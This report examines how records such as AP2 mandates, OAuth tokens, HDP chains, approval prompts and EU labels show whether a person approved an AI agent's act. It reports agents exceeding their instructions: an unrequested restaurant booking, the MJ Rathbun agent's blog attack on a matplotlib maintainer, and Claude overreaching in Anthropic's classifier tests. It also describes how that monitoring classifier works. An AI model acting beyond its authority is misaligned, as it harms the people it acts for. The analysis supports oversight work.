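AP2 describes its records as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", which overstates what they show in Ruth's case. If the trusted surface worked properly and nobody else had its key, a valid signature shows that the content was on her screen and that someone passed the fingerprint check, but not that she read it.

Even "on her screen" depends on how the surface builds its display. In one of AP2's examples, an agent asks a wallet to approve the purchase of an Adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. The agent writes both the text for the confirmation screen, with the rabbit's name, quantity and price, and the mandates that the wallet will sign. A compromised agent could describe the $150 rabbit in the text and put a different purchase in the mandates. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying what it signs, and a good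 wallet would compare the two or build its display directly from the mandates. But a shop that receives the mandate can't tell how carefully the wallet did this.

The confirmation text in the rabbit example doesn't mention returns. In the shoe example, the shop's signed checkout includes a 30-day returns policy. If a wallet used the rabbit example's layout for Ruth's shoe purchase, she would sign the returns policy without seeing it.

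Open mandates leave more room for mistakes. The sample's open Checkout Mandate gives the product's title as "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", but the size, a women's 9, appears only in the product code. The shop matches orders by the code and ignores the title, so a customer whose screen showed only titles could approve the wrong size and be unable to tell.

Having the agent repeat the request back gives Ruth a chance to catch such errors. This works well for a price, which she can check at a glance, but badly for a list of forty product codes. AP2 can prove that an order met the limits in a signed document, which falls short of its promised "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". How well those limits matched what Ruth intended depends on the agent that drafted them and on how closely she read them.

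Requiring mandates would still prevent some common failures. Jason Yeh's assistant booked a restaurant table when he had only asked it to look for one. If the restaurant had required a mandate before accepting his card details, the assistant would have had to ask him to approve the booking first. He might have approved it without thinking, but he could have refused.

### The FIDO Alliance and Verifiable Intent

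In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a key on the user's device. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would use AP2 as a starting point for specifications on purchases by agents.

Mastercard contributed a second framework, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work alongside AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines the consumer's verified identity, the instructions they gave the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The consumer must complete a biometric check before the agent can finish a purchase. How much this adds to AP2 depends on whether the recorded "instructions" are the consumer's own words or limits the agent derived from them. Ruth's own words would help settle the dispute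 over trail shoes, but the derived limits would contain the agent's mistake.

The alliance also set up a working group on how agents log in and act for people more generally, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Its tasks include "establishing clear boundaries between user-initiated and agent-initiated actions". This is close to the distinction a recipient needs, but a purchase within Ruth's limits is arguably both, since she started the task and the agent chose when to buy.

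FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a foundation that members will evaluate and develop further, so neither is a finished FIDO standard and the details could change. Separately, EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework is meant to give companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one standard to prevail, because that probably won't happen.

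It is hard to tell how many shops use AP2. Its documentation offers working samples with mock payment providers but no count of real purchases, and says users will hand purchases over to agents "in the near future". Shops can adopt AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for agents and shops to exchange carts and orders. In UCP, mandates are an optional extension, active only when both the shop and the agent's platform support it. The lack of a mandate is therefore not evidence that the customer didn't approve the order.

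Agents are already buying things. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Meta told investors that purchases through its Muse agent averaged more than $200. That figure doesn't show what the customers had approved, or whether any shop received a record of their approval.

### Could emails and posts carry mandates?

AP2's designers think their model could apply outside payments, and they let others define new types of mandate and limit. Ruth's €4,000 renewal would be the easiest case because it is nearly a purchase. The supplier would sign the terms, and the agent would present an open mandate with a €5,000 cap. Somebody would have to define a new limit for the notice period, and suppliers would have to put the period in a standard field. A supplier whose software didn't support that limit would have to refuse the agent's acceptance, but could ask for Ruth's approval instead.

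Closed mandates would technically also work for ordinary emails. A trusted surface could display the final text of the reply to Tom's dinner invitation, and Ruth could sign its hash with a key that the agent can't use. This resembles the military procedure for releasing messages, and it would be strong evidence that she approved that specific reply. But she would have to look at every message, which would remove most of the convenience of having an agent.

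Open mandates are much harder to create for emails and posts, because anyone who defines a new limit for AP2 must supply a method for evaluating it that ordinary code can carry out.

| Limit on the agent | Can ordinary code check it? |
|---|---|
| Write only to Tom, Anna or Lee | Yes |
| Send only this wording | Yes |
| Send at most five emails a day | Yes, but only a service that sees all of them can count |
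| Promise no more than €5,000 | Only if the message states the amount in a standard field |
| Decline politely | No |
| Don't be an asshole | No |

AP2 keeps language models out of the checking for two reasons. If models judged whether an email is polite, Tom's software and Ruth's could reach different verdicts on the same sentence, and the email could contain text written to manipulate the verdict. Ruth might still sensibly use a model to filter emails before they go out.

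A shop can also demand a mandate before it ships the shoes, and it has a reason to, since it may lose the money. An email reaches Tom's inbox without anyone asking for a mandate. A forum, like a shop, can hold a post until it receives a mandate. It could then label the post as approved by the account holder or as written under standing instructions. But checking costs money, and the harm from an unreviewed post usually falls on the person it attacks, so the forum has less reason to check than the shop does.

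A forum or blog host that wanted mandates would have to decide whether to accept open or closed ones. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published a blog post attacking a matplotlib maintainer, had told it to blog often about its work. An open mandate with limits that code can check, such as which blog and how many posts a day, would probably have allowed that post, with a valid signature. If the host had required closed mandates for posts about named people, the operator would have been shown the text before anyone else could read it.

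## Access tokens and approval prompts: what their records prove

Ordinary emails and forum posts don't come with mandates like AP2's. If Ruth, the studio owner, and her supplier disagreed about the €4,000 renewal, they would have to look at the two records most agent systems keep. An access token shows that someone let the agent use an account, and an approval log shows how someone answered when the agent asked before acting.

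### Connecting a mailbox

When Ruth connected the agent to her mailbox, she probably used OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service use an account on another without learning the password. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that reads someone's itinerary from an airline. For Ruth, it works roughly like this:

1. The agent's software sends her to her email provider's website with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
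2. She logs in, sees a screen listing the scopes, such as reading and sending mail, and clicks "Allow".
3. The provider gives the agent an access token, a string of characters that stands for this permission.
4. The agent includes the token in every request, and the provider checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

OAuth lets access continue while the user is offline so that, for example, a calendar can keep updating after its owner closes the laptop. When the agent accepts the renewal on 3 December, the provider may therefore be relying on a click from 1 October. The provider's records can show that Ruth allowed this agent to send mail, and when, but they would be the same whether she had dictated the acceptance that morning or forgotten that she had an agent.

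The records may not even prove that the agent sent the email. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two staff members at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that most access tokens work for whoever holds them. The post also warns people against giving an agent their password or running it under their account, because nobody can then tell from the logs whether the agent or the person acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to whoever operates it.

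### Naming the agent as well as the person

An OAuth extension called Token Exchange can record both. Its tokens may contain an `act` claim, short for "actor", which identifies who is acting for the person. With invented names, Ruth's token might include these fields:

```
{
  "sub": "ruth@studio.example",
  "act": { "sub": "studio-assistant" },
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "iat": 1796284800,
  "exp": 1796288400
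}
```

The first line identifies Ruth, and the second identifies the agent acting for her. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes how one `act` claim can contain another, so a token can also show that one agent passed the work to another.

The last two lines are the times of issue and expiry, which convert to nine and ten o'clock on the morning of 3 December. The issue time doesn't show when Ruth gave her approval. Software usually renews short-lived tokens automatically, so a token issued that morning can still depend on her click in October.

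South and colleagues add more detail by linking three tokens. Ruth's login provider issues the first, which identifies her. The second describes the agent and can list its limitations. Ruth signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes. It can also contain a summary of the agent's goal, a way to check whether Ruth has withdrawn her permission, and an address where services can log what the agent did.

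South and colleagues prefer to limit an agent with rules about which files, accounts and tools it may use, because ordinary software can enforce them. In their example, a user writes that the agent may work in the folders about "projectAlpha" but not in the financial ones. A language model turns the sentence into formal rules, and the user checks them before they take effect. This is a real review of the rules, but it doesn't cover the actions the agent later chooses.

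A token could record specific approval if its scope were narrow enough. NIST mentions an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much more detailed permissions than "send mail". Suppose Ruth read the renewal and then issued a token that covered only this contract, at €4,000, on terms with a particular hash. Issuing the token would then be her approval of the renewal. People rarely use tokens this way, because they usually connect an agent so that it can act without asking them again.

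### Following a job from one agent to the next

Ruth's instruction may pass through several agents before anything reaches the supplier. One plans the work, another compares contracts, and a third sends the email. The third gets its instruction from other software, with no evidence that a person wanted the email sent.

Dalugoda, who works at the company Helixar in Auckland, designed the Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) for this problem. A single token travels with the job. It begins with a signed statement of who authorised the work, what they authorised and when the authorisation expires, which is 24 hours later by default. Each agent then adds an entry, called a hop, with its name, the time and a summary of what it is doing. The signature on each hop covers everything before it, so any later change to an earlier entry makes the check fail. For the renewal, the token might contain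 this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | Ruth authorises "Handle this month's supplier renewals" |
| 08:31 | The planning agent passes the job to the contract agent |
| 09:10 | The contract agent compares the terms and recommends accepting |
| 09:14 | The email agent accepts the renewal at €4,000 |

Anyone with the issuer's public key and the current session's identifier can check the whole chain offline. The chain would show a supplier that the job began with Ruth's authorisation 44 minutes earlier, which is far better evidence than a click from October. But the table has only one human entry, and €4,000 doesn't appear in it.

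HDP records what Ruth authorised, but other software has to check whether an act fits that authorisation. The protocol also can't verify that an agent's summary of its own work is accurate. In the first version, a single key signs every hop, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded the entry but not which agent wrote it.

For risky steps, HDP allows a new authorisation that refers back to the earlier one. If the agents had to stop and get a new authorisation before accepting each contract, the chain would show another decision by Ruth just before each acceptance. But the format has no field for what was on her screen when she made that decision.

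The protocol is at an early stage. Dalugoda submitted it to the IETF in March 2026 as an individual draft, and no working group had adopted it by then. Few agents use signing of any kind. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of the 30 products it covered, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

### How an approval prompt works

An agent acts through tool calls. The language model produces a structured request, such as "send this text to this address", and ordinary software carries it out. That software can first show the request to a person and wait for an answer. If the person agrees, the software makes the call. If not, it returns the refusal to the model, which can try something else.

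Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required approval by default for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who tired of the prompts could click "don't ask again" or write rules that always allow certain commands.

In 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, answers most of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not Claude's own explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. The classifier doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a mode called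 Auto-review.

The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has a different kind of pause called elicitation. An agent can use it to ask for information it needs to finish a task, such as which of two delivery dates Ruth prefers. NIST considers this very useful for keeping an agent on course. But choosing a date doesn't mean Ruth has approved the order the agent then places.

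An action can therefore go ahead for several reasons, and only the first row below can amount to specific approval.

| Why the action went ahead | What Ruth agreed to |
|---|---|
| She clicked "approve" on this prompt | This act, if the prompt showed all of it |
| She clicked "don't ask again" last month | Later acts of the same kind |
| A rule in her settings allowed it | Whatever the rule covers |
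| The classifier allowed it | Letting the classifier decide, perhaps only by leaving the default on |

A log that recorded all four as "approved" would badly mislead a supplier.

### What a useful approval record contains

If Ruth did read the renewal and approve it on her phone, a good record would look something like this:

```
content:      SHA-256 hash of the email and attached terms
displayed:    full email; EUR 4,000; 12 months' notice
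shown at:     09:12:40
answered at:  09:14:05
answered by:  Ruth (fingerprint, phone)
answer:       approved
sent at:      09:14:22
```

The hash identifies the version Ruth approved, and the `displayed` line shows that the notice period was on her screen. The `answered by` line should record whether Ruth, a standing rule or a classifier gave the answer.

The first two times show that Ruth had the renewal on her screen for 85 seconds. The third shows how soon the agent acted on her answer, which matters because her approval might have been out of date by the following week.

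Zhou and Zhang (2026) discuss this last problem in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They distinguish a grant, which delegates authority for a task, from an approval, which explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. They note that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message waiting to be sent. A careful system would check again before sending and ask Ruth again if anything important had changed.

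Approvals are also hard to reconstruct from a conversation afterwards. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request) without agreeing to overwrite the project's history. People could make the same mistake with Ruth's chat log, because "sort out the renewals" can sound like approval of almost anything that happened next.

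Current products don't give outsiders a record like the one above. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent and its tools) and found that none produces an approval record a third party can verify.

### The European rule for payments

European payment law already requires a close link between an approval and what the person saw. When someone pays online, the bank may ask for an extra confirmation, such as a fingerprint in its app, which produces an authentication code. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise the rule, called dynamic linking, the code must match the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while confirming, and changing either one cancels the code.

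Suppose Ruth pays the supplier's invoice. Her bank's app shows €4,000 and the supplier's name, and she confirms with her fingerprint. If her agent then changes the amount to €4,400 or the payee to another company, the code no longer works and she has to confirm again. The permission she gave the agent in October to "make payments" would not replace this code.

The rule is practical because two facts about a payment nearly always matter, and both fit on a phone screen. It doesn't cover what the money buys, which is why AP2's closed mandates also include the cart. For a contract renewal, someone would have to choose which facts to display. Price, supplier, length and notice period would be a reasonable start, with a warning if the supplier has added a clause that wasn't in last year's contract. For a reply to Ruth's critic, the wording matters, so the screen would have to show the whole text.

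### Does approval show deliberation?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people answer prompts. In March 2026 it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it calculated the figure, so the rise may not mean much.

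Careful reviewers could produce a 97% approval rate, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 commands if only three were bad. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a command does, and they may reject one because they want a different design, without having spotted a danger. Still, the figure shows that many users engage with what they are approving when the question interests them.

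#### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

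| | Stopped the dangerous command | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode, given the same commands | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

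The results probably overstate how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no project to lose, and they had a reason to finish quickly. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic was also announcing a switch to auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, testers missed a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time, and the approvals would be reassuring only if these problems accounted for a large share of the misses.

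If 20 of every 1,000 acceptances contained a serious mistake, and principals reviewed them all but caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, about 17 bad acceptances would still go out to suppliers. The rate among approved acceptances would fall only from 2% to about 1.7%, so a supplier would learn almost nothing from "Ruth approved this" about whether the acceptance was free of mistakes. Ruth should do better than the testers, because a wrong price in an email is easier to notice than a dangerous shell command, and she would have to pay it. Nobody seems to have measured how much better she would do.

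A person who glances at "€4,000, twelve months" and presses "approve" has at least accepted responsibility for those terms. A classifier that caught 89% of the bad acceptances would give far better evidence than the approval that nothing had gone wrong, but its verdict wouldn't be evidence that Ruth wanted the contract, and it couldn't commit her to anything she hadn't authorised.

#### People who switch the prompts off

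Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. About 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

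People also use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. It attributes the increase to gradually growing trust, though some of it may come from users changing the default settings to suit themselves.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The company has some evidence that auto mode makes agents safer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen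 their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

This change makes it less likely that a person specifically approved the action a recipient sees. If Ruth's agent runs in auto mode and the classifier allows the renewal, no person has reviewed the acceptance, however good the classifier is.

### Fewer prompts in better places

NIST argues in a blog post that fatigue from frequent prompts undermines the accountability that approvals are supposed to provide. Anthropic's figures fit this argument, as do the affidavits that mortgage employees signed by the thousand.

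One remedy is to ask a person to approve the agent's intended actions together as a plan. NIST mentions such "flight plans". The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do look at plans. For a recipient, however, approval of a plan is only advance approval. Ruth is likely to consider the plan most carefully, but her supplier may learn less about the final act from that approval than from her response to a prompt she barely reads.

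South and colleagues suggest combining fixed rules, which allow routine actions and forbid others, with prompts for anything the rules don't cover. They acknowledge that it can be hard to decide which requests need a person. The system may ask too often, so that prompts pile up again, or let something important through without asking.

Ruth's agent might make 60 tool calls in a morning, most of them to read messages and save drafts. If it asked about each one, she would reach her fiftieth prompt before lunch. She would see only two prompts, for the renewal and the reply to the critic, if the agent asked only before committing the studio to a contract or publishing something about a named person. Whether it should also ask about the dinner invitation is less clear. A mistake there would be easy to correct, but Tom might care more than any supplier whether she had read his message.

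Showing fewer prompts is probably not enough, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. The content of each prompt should matter too, since a reviewer can judge "This commits the studio to €4,000 and twelve months' notice" more easily than a tool name and a block of code. Anthropic compared people with a classifier and didn't test a few clear prompts against many obscure ones, so the benefit of clearer prompts is still a reasonable guess.

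### The AI AGENT Act

American lawmakers have begun to consider what records consumer agents should keep. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would give people a right to use agents from other companies on large online platforms.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would require an agent to keep real-time records of the actions it took for the user and provide them on request. The agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". NIST would have 180 days to identify or develop standards for delegation credentials and for auditable records of what agents do. Contracts and terms of service couldn't waive the agent's duties.

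Neither the record-keeping duty nor the instruction to NIST distinguishes actions the user reviewed from actions the user never saw. Both concern "actions taken" for the user, so an agent could comply by logging "3 December, 09:14, accepted renewal, €4,000" whether or not the user had reviewed the renewal. The log would help Ruth discover what her agent had done, but it wouldn't help her supplier much, because the draft gives the supplier no right to see it and lets Ruth have entries deleted. If she told the agent to delete its records every week, the evidence could be gone before the first dispute.

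The version that Warner introduced also calls for real-time auditable records and standards on verifiable consent, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm describes no requirement to record whether the user reviewed each act. It notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an agent misunderstands. In its example, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. A log of actions would prove the booking and its price, but someone would also need the request and any later approval to judge whether the agent had exceeded what the user authorized.

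### NIST's concept paper

NIST had already started work on agents' identities and permissions. In February, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking the public for advice on a possible project. The paper comes closer than the bill to addressing review. In it, NIST asks how agents could log their actions and intent so that nobody can alter the records unnoticed, and how to ensure "non-repudiation for agent actions and binding back to human authorization". Non-repudiation means that someone can't credibly deny an act later.

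Booth and colleagues also want systems that can manage the whole range from human approval of each action to agents that act alone. They therefore recognise the difference between reviewed and unreviewed acts, but their paper poses questions and doesn't propose a format for recording which acts were reviewed. "Human authorization" could also mean either approval given in advance or approval of a specific action. A log would tie the renewal to a human authorisation whether it linked it to Ruth's click in October or to a fingerprint seconds before the email went out.

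The project would begin with agents inside companies, where one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Ruth's supplier would see her agent as one of these.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors, reports over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of them and now accepts comments continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's abbreviation for superintelligence). People can therefore still ask for separate fields to record whether the user allowed a kind of act and whether the user saw the specific act.

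## Disclosure labels: the EU rule for reviewed text and how readers react

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required a label on some AI-generated writing, unless someone has reviewed the writing and someone holds responsibility for publishing it. Many publishers would like to leave the label off, because experiments have repeatedly found that people trust a writer less after learning that AI helped.

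### What Article 50(4) requires

The rule applies to text that AI generated or manipulated and that someone publishes "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. Whoever uses the AI must disclose that the text is artificial. They don't have to if it "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it. (A separate exception covers some police work.)

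The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people could read it. Private correspondence doesn't count, even when it is for work, so the rule doesn't apply to most email. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment and consumer safety. Fantasy novels and most product descriptions fall outside the rule.

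People who use AI in a purely personal capacity have no duty to label. Ruth uses her agent for her design studio, so she has that duty. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, might have been exempt as a hobbyist even if the rule had been in force that February.

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the EU's AI Act, did not delay Article 50(4). It gave makers of existing AI systems until 2 December to meet a different duty, to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Text that an AI wrote before August still needs a label if someone publishes it later without review.

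The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a studio with a turnover of €400,000 would pay at most €12,000.

### A strict test with few records

The European Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Spelling checks and automated reviews don't count. Neither does an editorial policy by itself, or quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the text.

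Specific approval therefore doesn't always count as review. If Ruth's agent shows her an article and she presses "approve" without checking anything, she has agreed to that exact text but hasn't reviewed it in the Commission's sense. Advance approval never counts as review, because an instruction such as "post about council plans every week" is at best an editorial policy.

The exception also stops applying if an AI makes a substantive change, such as rewriting the opening paragraph, after the editor signs off. Correcting a comma presumably wouldn't matter. Similarly, under the military email procedure, a reviewer's changes can cancel earlier approvals.

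The record-keeping rules are much looser. They come from the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. About 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission's web page for the code.

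A signatory that wants to rely on the exception needs an internal policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describes the staff and procedures for reviewing text before publication. Under the code, this "does not entail having to document individual instances" of review. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures.

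If an authority doubted that anyone had read a particular article, it could ask for the policy and the name of the person responsible, but there might be no record of the review. The drafters presumably wanted to spare newsrooms the paperwork, and the code also protects editorial independence and journalists' sources. Signatories are free to record more. For Ruth, a log showing which version she saw, when she opened it and what she changed would take very little effort, and she could show it to the authority.

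The code's wording also leaves a possible loophole. It describes text that needs a label as text that nobody reviewed *and* for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this would let a publisher skip the label by accepting responsibility for an article that nobody had read. The Commission's guidelines rule this out, because the exception requires both review and editorial responsibility.

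The code provides icons for "AI generated" and "AI modified" text but none for text reviewed by a person. An unlabeled article could be human-written, AI-written and properly reviewed, outside the rule's scope, or breaking the rule. The proposed `AI-Disclosure` web header would let a publisher state that AI wrote the text and name the reviewer.

### An article about shop signs

Suppose the town council proposes to ban illuminated shop signs, which Ruth's studio designs. Her agent writes a 600-word article against the ban for the studio's public website, with figures on how much electricity the signs use. The ban is a matter of public interest, and Ruth is writing as a business owner. The site lists her as the person responsible, with her contact details.

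| What happened before publication | Does the article need a label? |
|---|---|
| Ruth checked the figures against the council's report, corrected one and approved the final text | No |
| The agent published it under a standing instruction while she was asleep | Yes |
| She glanced at the headline and pressed "approve" | Yes |
| She reviewed it properly, then the agent rewrote the opening to mention a new council vote | Yes, unless she reviews it again |

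If she follows the code, the label would show the letters "AI" near the headline or at the top of the text, where readers can see it without clicking.

A reader who sees no label can't tell whether Ruth checked the figures or only glanced at the headline. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority, which could ask Ruth how she reviewed the article. An invented electricity figure would be good evidence that she hadn't checked the facts, though careful reviewers also miss errors.

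The rule probably doesn't apply to the agent's reply to the critic who called the studio's work shoddy, because the quality of one studio's designs is hardly a matter of public interest, even on a public forum. If Ruth posted about shop signs as a resident, with no business interest, she wouldn't have to label that post either.

### Emails that an agent sends

Article 50(1) covers some of the email that Article 50(4) misses. It requires companies that supply AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI. The European Commission applies this to agents that handle correspondence, make bookings or negotiate contracts. The Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for, and gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top.

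The recipient must be able to see the disclosure, so a machine-readable mark that people can't see is not enough by itself. A vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough either. If Ruth's agent declines Tom's dinner invitation on its own, neither an `Auto-Submitted` header nor the line "Studio Assistant on behalf of Ruth" would be sufficient.

The guidelines don't require disclosure for AI output that people have "properly reviewed and sent" themselves, but a system isn't exempt merely because a person could review its output. If Ruth reads the draft and sends it to Tom, it needs no label. It is less clear whether it needs one if she approves the draft and the agent sends it.

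This duty falls on the company that makes the agent, so it applies even to private emails. It could have a large effect, since most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index did not disclose by default that they were AI.

### How much trust disclosure costs

According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), University of Arizona trust researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants to test how people react when others admit to using AI. Trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Familiarity with AI did not remove the effect.

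*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews on online marketplaces, reports that there were more than 3,000 participants and that trust fell whether or not they already suspected AI was involved. The percentages measure how much trust people expressed, so they don't show how many clients would leave a designer.

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman looked at something closer to Ruth's emails. As Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, describes the study, 1,158 full-time workers in the United States each read one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team. The scenarios varied in whether the participant or their supervisor had sent the email and how much AI had helped. Some also showed the prompt that the sender had given the AI. The figures below, for emails from a supervisor, come from Dolan and from the University of Florida's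 *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

| Share of participants who... | Little AI help | A lot of AI help |
|---|---|---|
| considered the supervisor sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| considered the message professional | 95% | 69–73% |
| agreed that the supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% when the prompt was hidden |

The emails written with a lot of AI help seemed no less effective, and most participants didn't object to a supervisor using AI for this kind of message. But some called it lazy or insincere, and several felt that a supervisor who cared would have written the congratulations personally. Participants also judged their own use of AI more leniently than their supervisor's.

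Reading a draft carefully before sending it may do little to address that complaint. Tom might well believe that Ruth had read every word of the email declining his invitation and still be hurt that she hadn't written it. A supplier would probably care less, since people don't expect a contract renewal to show affection. This is a guess, however, because Cardon and Coman tested only a congratulatory email.

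*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper by Schilke and Reimann (2026), offers an explanation that fits these reactions. In its experiments, people who learned of AI use saw the work as less typical of how such work is done, the person as less committed to it, and the result as less authentic. These changes lowered trust. Saying that a person reviewed the work might help show commitment, because checking takes effort, but it does less to persuade readers that the words are the sender's own.

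Other studies have found similar reactions. For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) collected 990 judgements from 261 people about six kinds of message. Disclosing AI authorship generally made the author seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. According to WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026), surveys by the organisation Trusting News found that 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, but 42% were less likely to trust a story after seeing such a disclosure.

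The loss of trust seems to come more from the disclosure than from the writing. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), AI alterations to unlabelled posts had no significant effect on readers' trust. When University of Zurich researchers labelled human-written headlines "AI-generated", readers were as sceptical of them as of headlines that AI had written. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* reports that readers took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article.

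### Does it help to mention a human reviewer?

If readers assume that "AI-generated" means no person was involved, Ruth could reasonably expect to lose less of their trust with the label "AI-drafted, checked by Ruth". The evidence is discouraging but limited. Schilke and Reimann tried softer wordings, including a statement that a human had reviewed the AI's output, and trust still fell. Ober does not report whether it fell less than it did after a plain admission of AI use, which is the comparison Ruth needs.

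Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins compared types of author in an experiment with 547 people, and registered their plan before collecting the data. They found a clear "AI penalty" both for messages that AI wrote entirely and for messages that a person wrote with AI's help. But writing with AI's help is different from reviewing, because someone who writes with AI may never check the final text, and a reviewer may not have written any of it.

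Two studies of news readers from 2026 come closer. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* used eye-tracking to study how people read articles with different labels. For articles mostly written by AI, the short label stated only that an AI tool had largely generated the text. The detailed label added that human editors had reviewed the final version, described what the AI had done, mentioned the publisher's principles and gave an address for reporting errors. If readers reacted differently to the two labels, any of these additions could be the reason.

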